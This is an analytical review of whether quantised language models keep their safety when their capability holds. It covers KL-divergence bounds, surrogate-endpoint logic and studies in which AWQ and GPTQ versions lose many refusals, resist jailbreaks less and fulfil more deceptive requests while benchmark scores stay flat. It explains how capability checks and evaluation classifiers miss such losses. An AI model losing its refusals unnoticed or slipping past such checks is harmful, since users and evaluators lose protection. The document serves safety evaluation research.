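In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) ran three models five times each on 12,148 ambiguous BBQ items. The quantised model gave the stereotyped answer at least once on 6–21% of the items where the 16-bit model never did. That figure is accurate, but it isn't a flip rate between versions that match in capability.

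| Model | New stereotyped answers, 4-bit | New stereotyped answers, 3-bit | Rise in perplexity, 4-bit | Rise in perplexity, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |

The 6–21% figure applies only at 3 bits, where the models had also become clearly worse at predicting text. It counts changes in one direction only, so total flips would be higher. The 4-bit results are closer to a capability match, but perplexity rose by less than 3% only for Mistral, not for all three models as the abstract states. Because the models sampled their answers at random, some items would have changed even without quantisation. This probably explains little of the result, since the share at 8 bits was at most 0.9%.

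### Near-identical probabilities

The third kind of match is between the probabilities behind the answers. Equal perplexity doesn't establish this match, because perplexity is another total, in which gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others. Suppose the original model gives each of a text's two tokens a probability of 0.5, while the quantised model gives them 0.8 and 0.3125. The probabilities multiply to 0.25 for both models, so both have a perplexity of 2. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) found that behaviour usually shifted under quantisation even when accuracy and perplexity held steady.

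Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids the cancellation. At each position it is

KL = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

where *p* is the original's probability for a token, *q* is the quantised model's, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The unit is the nat. KL is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the vocabulary in the example had just two tokens, the divergence would be 0.223 nats at the first position and 0.076 at the second, an average of 0.15.

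A low KL divergence means that the quantised model is close to the original, which is slightly different from performing well. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compares two ways of deleting weights from Gemma 3 4B that produced the same divergence, 0.10 nats, on mathematics problems. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. If the divergence is close to zero, though, the model's behaviour, including its refusals, can change very little.

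### What the strongest match would guarantee

Total variation is the natural measure for this argument. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and it runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. For one prompt, let P(y) be the probability that the original gives the complete answer *y*, let Q(y) be the same for the quantised model, and let R be the set of answers that count as refusals. Then

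P(R) − Q(R) = Σ [P(y) − Q(y)] over all *y* in R

Some of these differences may be negative. Leaving those out, and adding in the positive differences for answers outside R, can only make the sum larger. The result is the sum of all positive differences, which equals the total variation, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1 and whatever some answers lose others must gain. The same argument works with P and Q swapped. Averaging over the prompts gives

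|refusal rate of original − refusal rate of quantised model| ≤ ε

where ε is the average total variation. If the original refuses 90% of a set of harmful requests and ε is 0.02, the quantised model refuses between 88% and 92% of them. Qamar and colleagues prove a general version that also covers a judge whose labels vary from run to run. Nothing in the argument is special to refusals, so the same limit applies to over-refusal or any other property of the answers. It applies to the underlying rates, and a finite sample adds its own error.

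The inequality also lets us infer a minimum shift in a model's distribution over answers from a change in its refusal rate. GPTQ lowered Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate by 68 percentage points in the Banterhearts tests, so the model's distribution over answers to those requests must have moved by about 0.68 or more.

### Why a small divergence per token guarantees little

Nobody can list every possible answer of several hundred tokens, so evaluators measure divergence one token at a time. KL divergence makes it possible to get from there to whole answers, because it adds up. If the average is *k* nats per token along the original's own answers, the divergence over an answer of *L* tokens is *L* × *k*. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation:

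ε ≤ √(L × k ÷ 2)

The table gives the resulting limit on the change in refusal rate, in percentage points. A dash means the formula gives more than 100 points, which rules nothing out.

| KL per token (nats) | 1 token | 50 tokens | 500 tokens | Length at which the limit reaches 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 15.8 | 20,000 tokens |
| 0.001 | 2.2 | 15.8 | 50.0 | 2,000 tokens |
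| 0.01 | 7.1 | 50.0 | – | 200 tokens |
| 0.027 | 11.6 | 82.2 | – | 74 tokens |
| 0.108 | 23.2 | – | – | 19 tokens |

The last two rows use published values. Nikolić and colleagues count a version of the coding model Devstral Small 2 as near the original if its divergence is at most 0.027. Felicio reports a median divergence of 0.108 for 4-bit models made by plain rounding. To guarantee a change of no more than 2 points over 500 tokens, the divergence would have to be at most 2 × 0.02² ÷ 500 = 0.0000016 nats per token, about 1/67,000 of that median.

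If an evaluator's string-matching classifier reads only about the first 50 tokens, the 50-token column applies, because later differences cannot affect the label. The limit is then somewhat tighter, but 0.001 nats still allows a change of nearly 16 points.

These are worst cases. Felicio proved a related limit on how often a model's top-ranked token can change, and found that compressed models typically reached only 16% of it. So even when a limit is too loose to be useful, refusals may not have changed, and the evaluator has to measure them.

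### Why ordinary text says nothing about harmful requests

The limit holds only for the prompts where the divergence was measured. People usually measure it on ordinary text such as Wikipedia articles, where the model has nothing to refuse. In principle, two versions could have identical probabilities on all such text while one refuses every harmful request and the other refuses none. In practice, quantisation changes the probabilities a little on all text, but a low divergence on Wikipedia doesn't limit how much the versions can differ on other prompts.

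Averaging can hide a loss of refusals even on the right prompts. Suppose the first token decides whether the model refuses. The original refuses with probability 0.99, the quantised model refuses with probability 0.01, and after that first token they behave identically. The divergence at the first token is

0.99 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats

Over a 200-token refusal, this averages 0.0225 nats per token, below the 0.027 that counted as near the original for Devstral. The quantised model could therefore still count as near the original despite having lost almost all its refusals. If only one text in 10,000 were a harmful request, and all texts were the same length, the average would be about 0.000002 nats per token.

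The same KL value can mean different amounts of change on different kinds of text, even when all of it is harmless. Felicio measured 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models and found that the share of top-ranked tokens that change is roughly proportional to √KL, with a constant that depends on the text. At a KL of 0.01 nats, about 2.2% of top-ranked tokens would change on mathematics problems and 4.6% on Wikipedia text. The share of changed tokens tracked average total variation much more consistently across texts and was usually within about 30% of it.

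Two versions of a model can have similar perplexity but differ in how often they refuse. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou found in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* that quantising the intermediate values Mistral 7B stores as it reads made it lose 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

### Text similarity is not capability

Some evaluations also compare the text of the two versions' answers. ROUGE scores measure how many words and word sequences two texts share, and BERTScore uses another language model to compare the tokens' meanings in context. These scores don't measure capability because neither version's answer is checked against a correct one, though they can look like capability results because they run from 0 to 1 and appear alongside benchmark scores. A quantised model that repeats the original's wrong answer gets a perfect similarity score, and would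 score lower if it corrected the mistake.

Kurtić and colleagues properly use similarity scores to measure how close a quantised model's output is to the original's, and report them separately from accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits, BERTScore was 0.90 while ROUGE-L, which compares word order, was only 0.41. BERTScore stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 across all their models and formats, so it barely separated versions whose wording differed considerably. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose would probably also get a high BERTScore. A high score therefore doesn't show that the quantised model is capable or that it still refuses what the original refused.

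### What a substitute for a safety test must satisfy

Using capability to infer safety means using one measurement in place of another. Medical researchers have a long literature on this problem, because trials often use a surrogate endpoint, something they can measure sooner than the outcome patients care about. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, for example, examines whether relapses in the first year of treatment for multiple sclerosis can stand in for lasting disability at two years. It tests four conditions based on work by the statistician Ross Prentice:

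- The treatment affects the true outcome.
- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
- Once the surrogate is taken into account, the treatment tells you nothing more about the true outcome.

Here quantisation is the treatment, capability is the surrogate and safety is the true outcome. The last condition does most of the work. In symbols it is

P(safety | capability, precision) = P(safety | capability)

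If the capability score captures all of quantisation's effect on safety, 4-bit versions should be as safe as 16-bit versions with the same score. If the 4-bit versions refuse less often, quantisation has affected safety in a way the score doesn't measure.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this test a very high and probably unrealistic standard, since the surrogate has to account for the whole effect of the treatment. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* likewise considers Prentice's criteria important as concepts but of limited use in practice. It also describes a later approach that requires causal necessity, meaning that the treatment can affect the true outcome only if it also affects the surrogate. An evaluator assumes this when arguing that safety cannot have changed because capability hasn't. Mistral's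 lost refusals are evidence against the assumption when perplexity is the measure of capability, unless one regards a 3% rise in perplexity as a real change in capability.

Correlation across models is the third of Prentice's conditions, and it can easily hold when the fourth does not. Suppose four models have capability scores of 50, 60, 70 and 80 and refuse 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of harmful requests. Quantisation does not change their capability scores but lowers every refusal rate by 10 points. Capability and refusals are still perfectly correlated at each precision, and the correlation across all eight versions is 0.91. Yet anyone who inferred from the unchanged capability scores that quantisation had not affected safety would be wrong about every model.

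Nikolić and colleagues found a correlation that fails among the versions an evaluator would need it for, although it relates KL divergence to benchmark scores, not to safety. Across 28 quantised versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, those with higher divergence scored worse, with a rank correlation of −0.72. Among the 17 versions closest to the original, the correlation was zero. For Devstral, it weakened from −0.86 across all versions to −0.24 among the closest ones, and the latter was not statistically significant. The badly damaged versions had produced most of the correlation. An evaluator who relies on a capability match has already excluded those versions, so a correlation that depends on them does not help.

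The AI evaluation literature also requires that a test measure what it claims to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls this construct validity and notes that AI evaluators have paid it little attention. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) recommends defining a broad concept explicitly before choosing a test. "Safety" might be defined as "declines requests for help with serious crimes and answers harmless ones", which a mathematics benchmark fairly obviously doesn't measure. The benchmark could still predict safety, but someone would have to show that it does. Running the same test on both versions isn't enough either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison.

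For quantised models, then, a substitute measure should at least:

- change whenever quantisation changes safety by more than the evaluator is willing to tolerate;
- do so among versions of the same model that are close to the original;
- have passed this test on models and quantisation methods other than those used to develop it.

Researchers can check these points only on models whose originals they can run. The check also needs an equivalence test, since failing to find a difference in safety does not show that there is none.

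### What each kind of match needs from the original

All three kinds of match require a reference, though here too evaluators can sometimes use published records instead of running the original.

| Kind of match | What the developer would have to publish |
|---|---|
| Equal totals | The benchmark scores and their standard errors |
| Same outcome on every item | The result for each item |
| Near-identical probabilities | The text and the original's probabilities at each token |

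Developers routinely publish the first. Nikolić and colleagues show how to make the third manageable by storing only the most likely tokens. Storing all 248,320 probabilities that Qwen3.6 produces at each token takes about 485 KB, or roughly 500 GB for a million tokens. Storing only the top 60 takes 480 bytes per token, or less than half a gigabyte for a million. The evaluator then runs the quantised model on the same text and compares its probabilities with the stored ones. The shortened record gives only an approximate KL divergence, so Pinsker's inequality no longer strictly applies. But a developer who can make such a record on harmful requests can also count how many of them the original model refuses, and that count would be more useful to a safety evaluator than any of the three kinds of capability match.

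## Whether safety stays the same when capability does

An evaluator who can't run the higher-precision reference may still know from published benchmark scores that the quantised model is about as capable as the original. It is tempting to argue from there to safety:

1. Quantisation disturbs the weights only slightly.
2. Any disturbance that damaged safety would also damage capability.
3. Capability is undamaged.
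4. Therefore safety is undamaged.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that damage to safety would also show up as lost capability. This is plausible if rounding errors are small and spread fairly evenly over the model, because it would be odd for such errors to destroy refusals and spare everything else.

Studies that ran the higher-precision reference show that safety can change even when capability does not, mostly with AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits. At 8 bits, safety usually stays the same when capability does. But much of the published evidence on both sides is weaker than it looks, either because the capability tests could hardly have detected a loss or because the scoring did not distinguish a change of wording from a change of behaviour.

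### How small the disturbance is

Rounding to 4 bits can change a single weight by two-thirds, as in the worked example at the start, so "slightly" can only describe the change to the model as a whole. By one internal measure, that change is slight. Researchers can find a direction in a model's activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and appears to drive refusals. Kadadekar measured this refusal direction in 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions of six models. In all 11, its cosine similarity to the FP16 direction was above 0.97, which means it had turned by less than about 14 degrees. But one of those versions, the GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, lost 150 of its 206 refusals.

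Experiments with random noise give the argument some support. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* cites work by Peng and colleagues (2024), who found that a model's average safety stays intact when random changes to its weights keep it within a certain distance of the original. It also cites studies in which noise in the weights or activations eroded safety. An evaluator can't tell from a benchmark score how close a quantised model is to the edge of the safe region. Quantisation errors also aren't random, since GPTQ shapes them to suit its calibration text.

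### Whether quality and refusals fall together

Kadadekar tested the shortcut directly on 51 combinations of model and format, or "rows". Six are references (Q8_0 for the two 7B models), and the other 45 are quantised versions to compare with them. Each row covers the model's answers to 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. The main quality measure was BERTScore, which here compares the model's answer with a sample answer supplied with the task.

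A row counts as "hidden danger" if BERTScore falls by no more than 2 points while the refusal rate falls by at least 10. It counts as "near-hidden danger" if BERTScore falls by up to 5 points and the refusal rate again falls by at least 10. Nine rows met the first definition and one met the second. The table lists all ten, with their scores on MMLU and ARC (a test of school science questions), from Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026). All figures are changes in percentage points, and a dash marks a score Banterhearts lists as pending.

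| Model and format | BERTScore | MMLU | ARC | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | +12.3 | +1.5 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | +2.1 | −7.0 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −4.9 | −19.5 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | +8.8 | −0.5 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −1.7 | −4.0 | −20.9 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | +15.5 | +63.0 | −55.5 |
| Mistral 7B, AWQ | −1.5 | – | – | −15.9 |
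| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | – | – | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Q2_K (near) | −2.1 | −3.8 | −6.5 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −8.8 | −5.5 | −12.3 |

Seven of the ten are AWQ or GPTQ versions, of which the study had only 11. Among the other four, the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B also refused much less often (down 24.5 and 47.7 points), but their BERTScore fell by about 13 points, so a quality check would have caught them.

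Kadadekar also correlated quality measures with safety measures separately within each model. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. For BERTScore and refusals it ran from +0.94 in Qwen2.5-1.5B to −0.69 in Phi-2. This sounds more dramatic than it is. Each correlation rests on at most eight versions of a model. If quality and safety were unrelated, each of the six models would be equally likely to show either sign, and all six would agree with probability

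2 × (1/2)^6 ≈ 3.1%

About 35 of the 36 pairings would then split by chance alone. The splits are therefore what we would expect if quality carried no information about safety, which already weakens the argument. They don't show that better quality goes with worse safety in some model families. Kadadekar treats the correlations as a rough screen and bases the case on the ten rows.

For an evaluator it matters more how often a version that passes a quality check has lost refusals anyway. Banterhearts publishes enough scores to count this for 43 versions with BERTScore and 41 with MMLU:

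| Result of the check | Versions | Lost at least 10 points of refusals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore fell by 2 points or less, or rose | 35 | 10 | 29% |
| BERTScore fell by more than 2 points | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| MMLU fell by 2 points or less, or rose | 22 | 7 | 32% |
| MMLU fell by more than 2 points | 19 | 6 | 32% |

The ten in the top line are Kadadekar's nine hidden-danger rows plus Llama 3.2 3B at Q4_K_M, whose refusal rate fell by exactly 10 points but which Kadadekar doesn't list. BERTScore had some value as a warning and MMLU had none. Versions that failed the BERTScore check had lost refusals about twice as often as those that passed. These shares are rough because there are few versions and many come from the same model.

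The quantisation format predicted drops in refusal rate far better than either score did. The refusal rate fell by at least 10 points in all seven AWQ and GPTQ versions that passed the BERTScore check, compared with 3 of the 28 GGUF versions. Some of this difference may come from the software, because the AWQ and GPTQ versions ran in a different program from their references.

A wider comparison found no link between capability and safety either. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger compressed Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B in several ways and measured how much of the original's performance and safety each copy kept. Across 17 copies, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04. With so few copies, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to +0.45, so a moderate correlation is still possible. Only six of the copies were quantised. The others were either pruned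 (some weights were deleted) or distilled (a smaller model was trained to imitate the original).

Other aspects of what von Rad and colleagues call reliability did follow capability. Truthfulness, robustness and ethics had rank correlations with performance of 0.73 to 0.90. This isn't surprising for truthfulness and ethics, since many of those tests involve recognising a false claim or judging which of two actions is wrong, which takes much the same knowledge and reasoning as a capability test. Declining a harmful request is different, because a model can know that a request is harmful and still comply.

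### Whether capability was really undamaged

The ten rows are counterexamples to the argument only if the quantised versions matched their references in capability, and several did not. Llama 3.2 1B at Q3_K_S fell from 44.0% to 24.5% on ARC, about what guessing among four answers would give. Qwen2.5-7B at Q2_K lost 8.8 points on MMLU. BERTScore rose in both cases, so an evaluator who relied on it instead of accuracy would have missed the damage.

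The large gains are just as hard to trust. Phi-2 scored 8.0% on ARC at FP16, far below chance, and 71.0% after GPTQ. Banterhearts attributes this to formatting, because the scoring program could not read most of the original's answers but could read the GPTQ copy's. These scores therefore don't show whether Phi-2 became more or less capable. Llama 3.2 1B's ROUGE-L score, which measures text similarity, doubled from 0.27 to 0.54 after GPTQ, while the share of distinct four-word sequences in its answers fell from 99.6% to 84.8%. Banterhearts concludes that the copy was producing repetitive text that overlapped with the sample answers.

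That leaves Llama 3.2 3B as the best evidence in the table. After GPTQ, it answered 5 fewer of the 285 MMLU questions and 8 fewer of the 200 ARC questions correctly, but it refused 46 fewer of the 220 harmful requests. Even here the capability match is approximate, since Banterhearts estimates that tests of this size reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more.

A test can't show a loss of accuracy if the model was already guessing, and this affects *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*. Its abstract contrasts Qwen2.5-7B's small loss of accuracy at 4 bits with a 17.8% loss of refusals. The accuracy figure, 1.7%, comes from MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance exam questions. Both percentages are relative. In points, accuracy fell by 0.5, from 29.7% to 29.2%, but guessing would score 25%, so Qwen started only 4.7 points above chance.

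MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination, is a fairer test. Qwen scored 59.6% at FP16 and 58.9% at 4 bits, a relative loss of 1.2%. Its refusals fell from about 168 to 138 out of 450. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the 95% interval for the fall in refusals would run from about 0.5 to 13 percentage points. So the study does include a model that kept its accuracy and probably refused less, though the size of the fall in refusals is very uncertain.

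The same study's result for Meditron-7B is much less informative. The model scored 27.7% on MedQA at every precision and 50.0% on a yes-or-no test of spotting false medical statements, both close to chance. Its MedMCQA score held steady at 59.0%, but its refusals fell only from about 46 to 33, and the researchers note that their keyword classifier probably missed some refusals.

At 4 bits, by contrast, Llama 3.1 8B's score on HealthBench, a test of open-ended medical conversations, fell from 0.494 to 0.380, while its refusal rate rose by 5.6% in relative terms. The researchers suspect that the classifier may have caused this rise. The model also graded its own HealthBench answers, so quantisation may have changed the grading as well as the answers. If the result is right, capability and refusals can each fall without the other.

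Whether a quantised model counts as undamaged also depends on which abilities the evaluator tests. von Rad and colleagues found that a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.1 8B kept 99.9% of the original's score on knowledge tests, but its score on 500 competition mathematics problems fell from 30.2% to 19.8%. Qwen2.5-7B is a better case for studying whether safety stays the same when capability does, because its GPTQ copy kept about 99% of both knowledge and reasoning, though only 91% of its ability to follow detailed instructions.

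*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) makes the strongest claim that quantisation damages models unevenly. It compared a 16-bit Qwen3-4B with 8-bit, AWQ and plain 4-bit (INT4) versions and concluded that safeguards can degrade while other abilities hold up. Each test of written answers used 300 prompts. The intervals below are probably somewhat too wide because they treat answers from the two versions being compared as independent samples.

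| Test | 16-bit | INT4 | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench: explicit instructions followed | 83.3% | 82.3% | −1 (−7 to +5) |
| WildChat: ordinary requests answered well | 66.0% | 57.7% | −8 (−16 to −1) |
| DeceptionBench: deceptive requests fulfilled | 42.7% | 53.7% | +11 (+3 to +19) |
| SORRY-Bench: harmful requests fulfilled | 14.7% | 19.0% | +4 (−2 to +10) |

Only the changes on WildChat, which measures usefulness, and DeceptionBench, which measures safety, are clearly different from zero. An evaluator who had looked only at InFoBench would have seen no damage and wrongly inferred that the safeguards were intact, while the WildChat result would have been a warning. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that vague or subtle requests suffer most. The results fit that explanation, but four tests on one model can't establish it.

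### How much of the lost safety comes from the scoring

Banterhearts obtained the refusal losses in the ten-row table by matching set phrases, although Kadadekar describes a judge, Gemma 3 12B, as the source of the primary safety labels. The judge gives quite different losses. "At most" in the table means that Kadadekar reports only the largest change for any model at that level.

| Version | Refusals lost, string matching | Refusals lost, judge |
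|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | 68.2 points | 44.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | 61.8 | 37.4 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | 55.5 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Q2_K | 56.8 | at most 16.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Q3_K_S | 13.6 | at most 8.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Q4_K_M | 10.0 | at most 2.7 |

Without the last line, this version would look like the clearest counterexample in the data. It ran in the same program as its reference and scored the same on MMLU (54.7%) and ARC (70.5%), yet string matching counted 22 fewer refusals out of 220 requests. The judge found a change of no more than 6, so most of the apparent loss was probably a change in how the model worded its refusals.

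String matching can also understate a loss. At Q8_0, it recognised refusals in only 23.6% of Mistral 7B's answers, while the judge found them in 91.3%, so the most string matching could show was a fall of 23.6 points. Kadadekar gives the largest change the judge found as 56.8 points for any AWQ version and 51.4 for any GPTQ version. The smaller models' judge scores are all too low to fall that far, so both figures must come from 7B models, almost certainly Mistral. If so, Mistral's AWQ version lost over half its refusals, while its BERTScore fell by 1.5 points and string matching showed a loss of only 15.9.

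The judge's figures weaken the case against GGUF versions but not the case against AWQ and GPTQ. Changing judges made little difference. Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 answers, and its labels matched Gemma's on 89.9% of them (kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.873). Agreement was 98.0% on BBQ, 91.1% on AdvBench, 86.1% on jailbreaks and 73.8% on TruthfulQA. Claude was stricter about harmful answers that included disclaimers. Kadadekar reports that none of the ten rows changed category. That is reassuring about the judge, but it is hard to reconcile with the Q3_K_S row, where Gemma's labels put the loss below the 10-point threshold. Both judges are language models, and people have not checked the answers on which they disagreed.

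The safety result in *UNICOMP* has a similar weakness. GPTQ lowered the overall safety score to 84% of the original's for Llama and 87% for Qwen. The score averages three parts, and nearly all the loss comes from one, resistance to jailbreaks. For Llama, that part fell from 87.0 to 37.0, while refusal of plainly worded harmful requests rose from 87.0 to 88.7. Von Rad and colleagues labelled the jailbreak answers with a small classifier, which agreed with a human rater on only 8 of 13 sampled answers. It often went wrong when the prompt had asked for an unusual format, such as replacing letters with digits. The researchers advise caution about the absolute rates but argue that comparisons between models are less affected, because the same classifier labels every model's answers. This holds only if quantisation doesn't change how often a model answers in formats the classifier often mislabels.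 Three differently compressed copies of Qwen also have exactly the same jailbreak score, 35.00, which is a strange coincidence on a test of 1,300 prompts.

A judge can also take nonsense for compliance. Agnihotri and colleagues gave 450 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench to the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The judge found that it fulfilled 56.7% of them at 16 bits and 77.6% at INT4, a rise of 94 answers. But a separate check for repetition classed 42% of the INT4 answers as incoherent. Fulfilled and incoherent answers together come to

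349 + 189 = 538

which is 88 more than the 450 answers that exist. At least 88 answers must therefore have been both. In principle, incoherent answers could account for almost the whole rise. Some repetitive answers may still contain harmful material, but the result doesn't show that the model became much more dangerous.

This does not count against the argument from capability either. The 1.7B model's score on a programming test fell from 41.5% to 9.2% at INT4, and any sensible capability check would have rejected it. Its multiple-choice scores changed much less, falling by 2.6 points on BBQ and rising by 2.9 on TruthfulQA. Apparently, a model can still assign the highest probability to the right option after it has lost the ability to write a coherent paragraph.

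### Where safety held

At 8 bits, capability and safety stay close to the reference in nearly every comparison. The clinical study found no loss above 1.9% on its multiple-choice tests and no measurable reduction in refusals for any of its five models. For the four small models that Banterhearts could run at FP16, Q8_0 changed the refusal rate, measured by string matching, by at most 1.8 points. In *Jagged Robustness*, the 8-bit Qwen3-4B fulfilled slightly fewer harmful requests than the original (13.3% against 14.7%), though its rate on DeceptionBench rose by 4.3 points, which is within sampling error. In *UNICOMP*, SmoothQuant slightly raised Llama's resistance to jailbreaks and lowered Qwen's from 87.0 to 79.5.

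Refusal rates also seem to change little at moderate GGUF levels. At Q5_K_M, none of Banterhearts' six models had a refusal rate more than 3.2 percentage points from its reference, or 7 of 220 requests. At Q4_K_M, the judge found no change above 2.7 points. A 4-bit model can therefore match its original in both capability and safety, but it can also match in capability while losing a third of its refusals.

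*Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantisation can strengthen a model's tendency to refuse as well as weaken it, and that the effect doesn't always grow steadily as the bits decrease. As measured by string matching, Llama 3.2 3B refused 76.4% of harmful requests at FP16, 66.4% at Q4_K_M and 95.0% at Q3_K_S, where its MMLU score had fallen by 11 points. An evaluator who took that fall as a sign of reduced safety would have been wrong about the direction, although the higher refusal rate may simply be over-refusal.

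Results for Qwen2.5-7B, which three of these studies tested, show how much depends on the method and the test:

| Study and format | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Banterhearts, Q4_K_M (from Q8_0) | MMLU 73.7% → 73.0% | Refusals 93.2% → 94.5% |
| Banterhearts, AWQ (from Q8_0) | – | Refusals down 14.1 points |
| *Clinical Benchmarks*, GPTQ 4-bit | MedQA 59.6% → 58.9% | Refusals of harmful medical requests 37.3% → 30.7% |
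| *UNICOMP*, AWQ | Knowledge 99.0% retained | Jailbreak resistance 87.0 → 77.9; refusal of plain misuse 91.0 → 89.4 |
| *UNICOMP*, GPTQ | Knowledge 99.1% retained | Jailbreak resistance 87.0 → 59.5; refusal of plain misuse 91.0 → 87.9 |

All of these are 4-bit versions of one model, and the studies that report capability show little or no loss. The change in safety ranges from a slight gain to a loss of 27 points. Three differences probably explain most of this spread.

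Results differ on whether GPTQ or AWQ better preserves safety. In *UNICOMP*, GPTQ did worse than AWQ on jailbreaks for both models. In Banterhearts' tests, neither was consistently worse. Measured by string matching, GPTQ lost more refusals than AWQ for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but fewer for Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. The GGUF versions did best, but at Q4_K_M they also use almost one more bit per weight. Their advantage may come from the extra precision, or from using it for the more sensitive parts of the model, rather than from anything else about GGUF.

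The loss of safety also seems to depend on the type of request. Under GPTQ, Qwen lost only about 3 points on plain misuse but 27 on jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are likely to reveal damage first, because when a prompt already pushes a model close to complying, a small further disturbance is enough to make it comply. These results are only weak evidence, since the classifier is unreliable.

Model size probably matters, though the evidence is mixed. Agnihotri and colleagues saw coherence collapse at 1.7 billion parameters but not at 4 billion. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* cites a 2026 study of GGUF models in which failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. However, Mistral 7B seems to have lost more refusals under AWQ than the 1-billion-parameter Llama did. None of the safety results here comes from a model with more than about 8 billion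 parameters, while the models whose references are hardest to run have hundreds of billions. Kadadekar warns against extending the findings even to 13 billion without new tests. Larger models may well be more robust, but an evaluator would have to assume this because these studies did not test them.

### Why refusals might suffer first

Several explanations could account for a quantised model losing refusals and little else. None has strong evidence behind it yet.

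Banterhearts and the clinical study both calibrated on 128 passages of WikiText-2, which consists of Wikipedia articles and contains no refusals. A method that preserves behaviour on such text may do so by changing behaviour on other text. For example, a layer might have two weights, 0.44 and 0.43, which must be rounded to a grid with steps of 0.10 and which always receive an input of 1 on the calibration text. Plain rounding turns both into 0.40. GPTQ rounds 0.44 to 0.40, adds the lost 0.04 to the other weight to compensate, and rounds the resulting 0.47 to 0.50.

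| Input | Original output | Plain rounding | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration text: 1 and 1 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Harmful request: 0 and 1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Compensation reduces the error on the calibration text from 0.07 to 0.03, but increases it from 0.03 to 0.07 on the harmful request, which uses the weights differently. The same can happen in real layers, which have thousands of weights and far more varied inputs.

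Calibration text can change a model a great deal. In the clinical study, replacing WikiText-2 with medical exam questions lowered 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B's MedQA score from 53.1% to 26.9%, although the new text came from MedQA's own training set. When von Rad and colleagues calibrated an AWQ copy of Qwen on reasoning problems, its score on a test of common sense fell from 79.6% to 54.7%. But neither group measured refusals after changing the text, and Banterhearts lists calibration with harmful prompts and refusals as an experiment still to do. The explanation also doesn't cover every case, because AWQ reduces refusals without using GPTQ's compensation step.

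If refusals depend on a few weights, quantisation errors in those weights would hurt safety while barely affecting average performance. Kadadekar looked for neurons that respond very differently to harmful and harmless prompts, taking the top 5% in each layer he tested. Quantisation error was 1.39 times as large in these neurons as in the others, far too large a gap to be chance. But the gap was just as large in versions that kept their refusals as in hidden-danger versions (p = 0.98), so it doesn't explain why some versions failed. Neurons chosen for strong responses may have larger errors simply because their activations are larger.

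The refusal direction also survived in every version Kadadekar tested. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise* cites work by Chhabra and Khalili (2025) that found the same under 8-bit quantisation and AWQ. A quantised model still seems to recognise harmful requests. Failures may therefore occur between recognising the request and writing the answer, or the signal may keep its direction but lose strength. Kadadekar suggests measuring that strength but has not done so.

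Kadadekar cites research arguing that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model that starts with "I can't" will usually finish the refusal, and one that starts with "Sure" will usually help. If so, quantisation could remove a refusal by changing one early token, which would barely affect a benchmark average. The example in which a model lost nearly all its refusals at a divergence of 0.0225 nats per token works this way.

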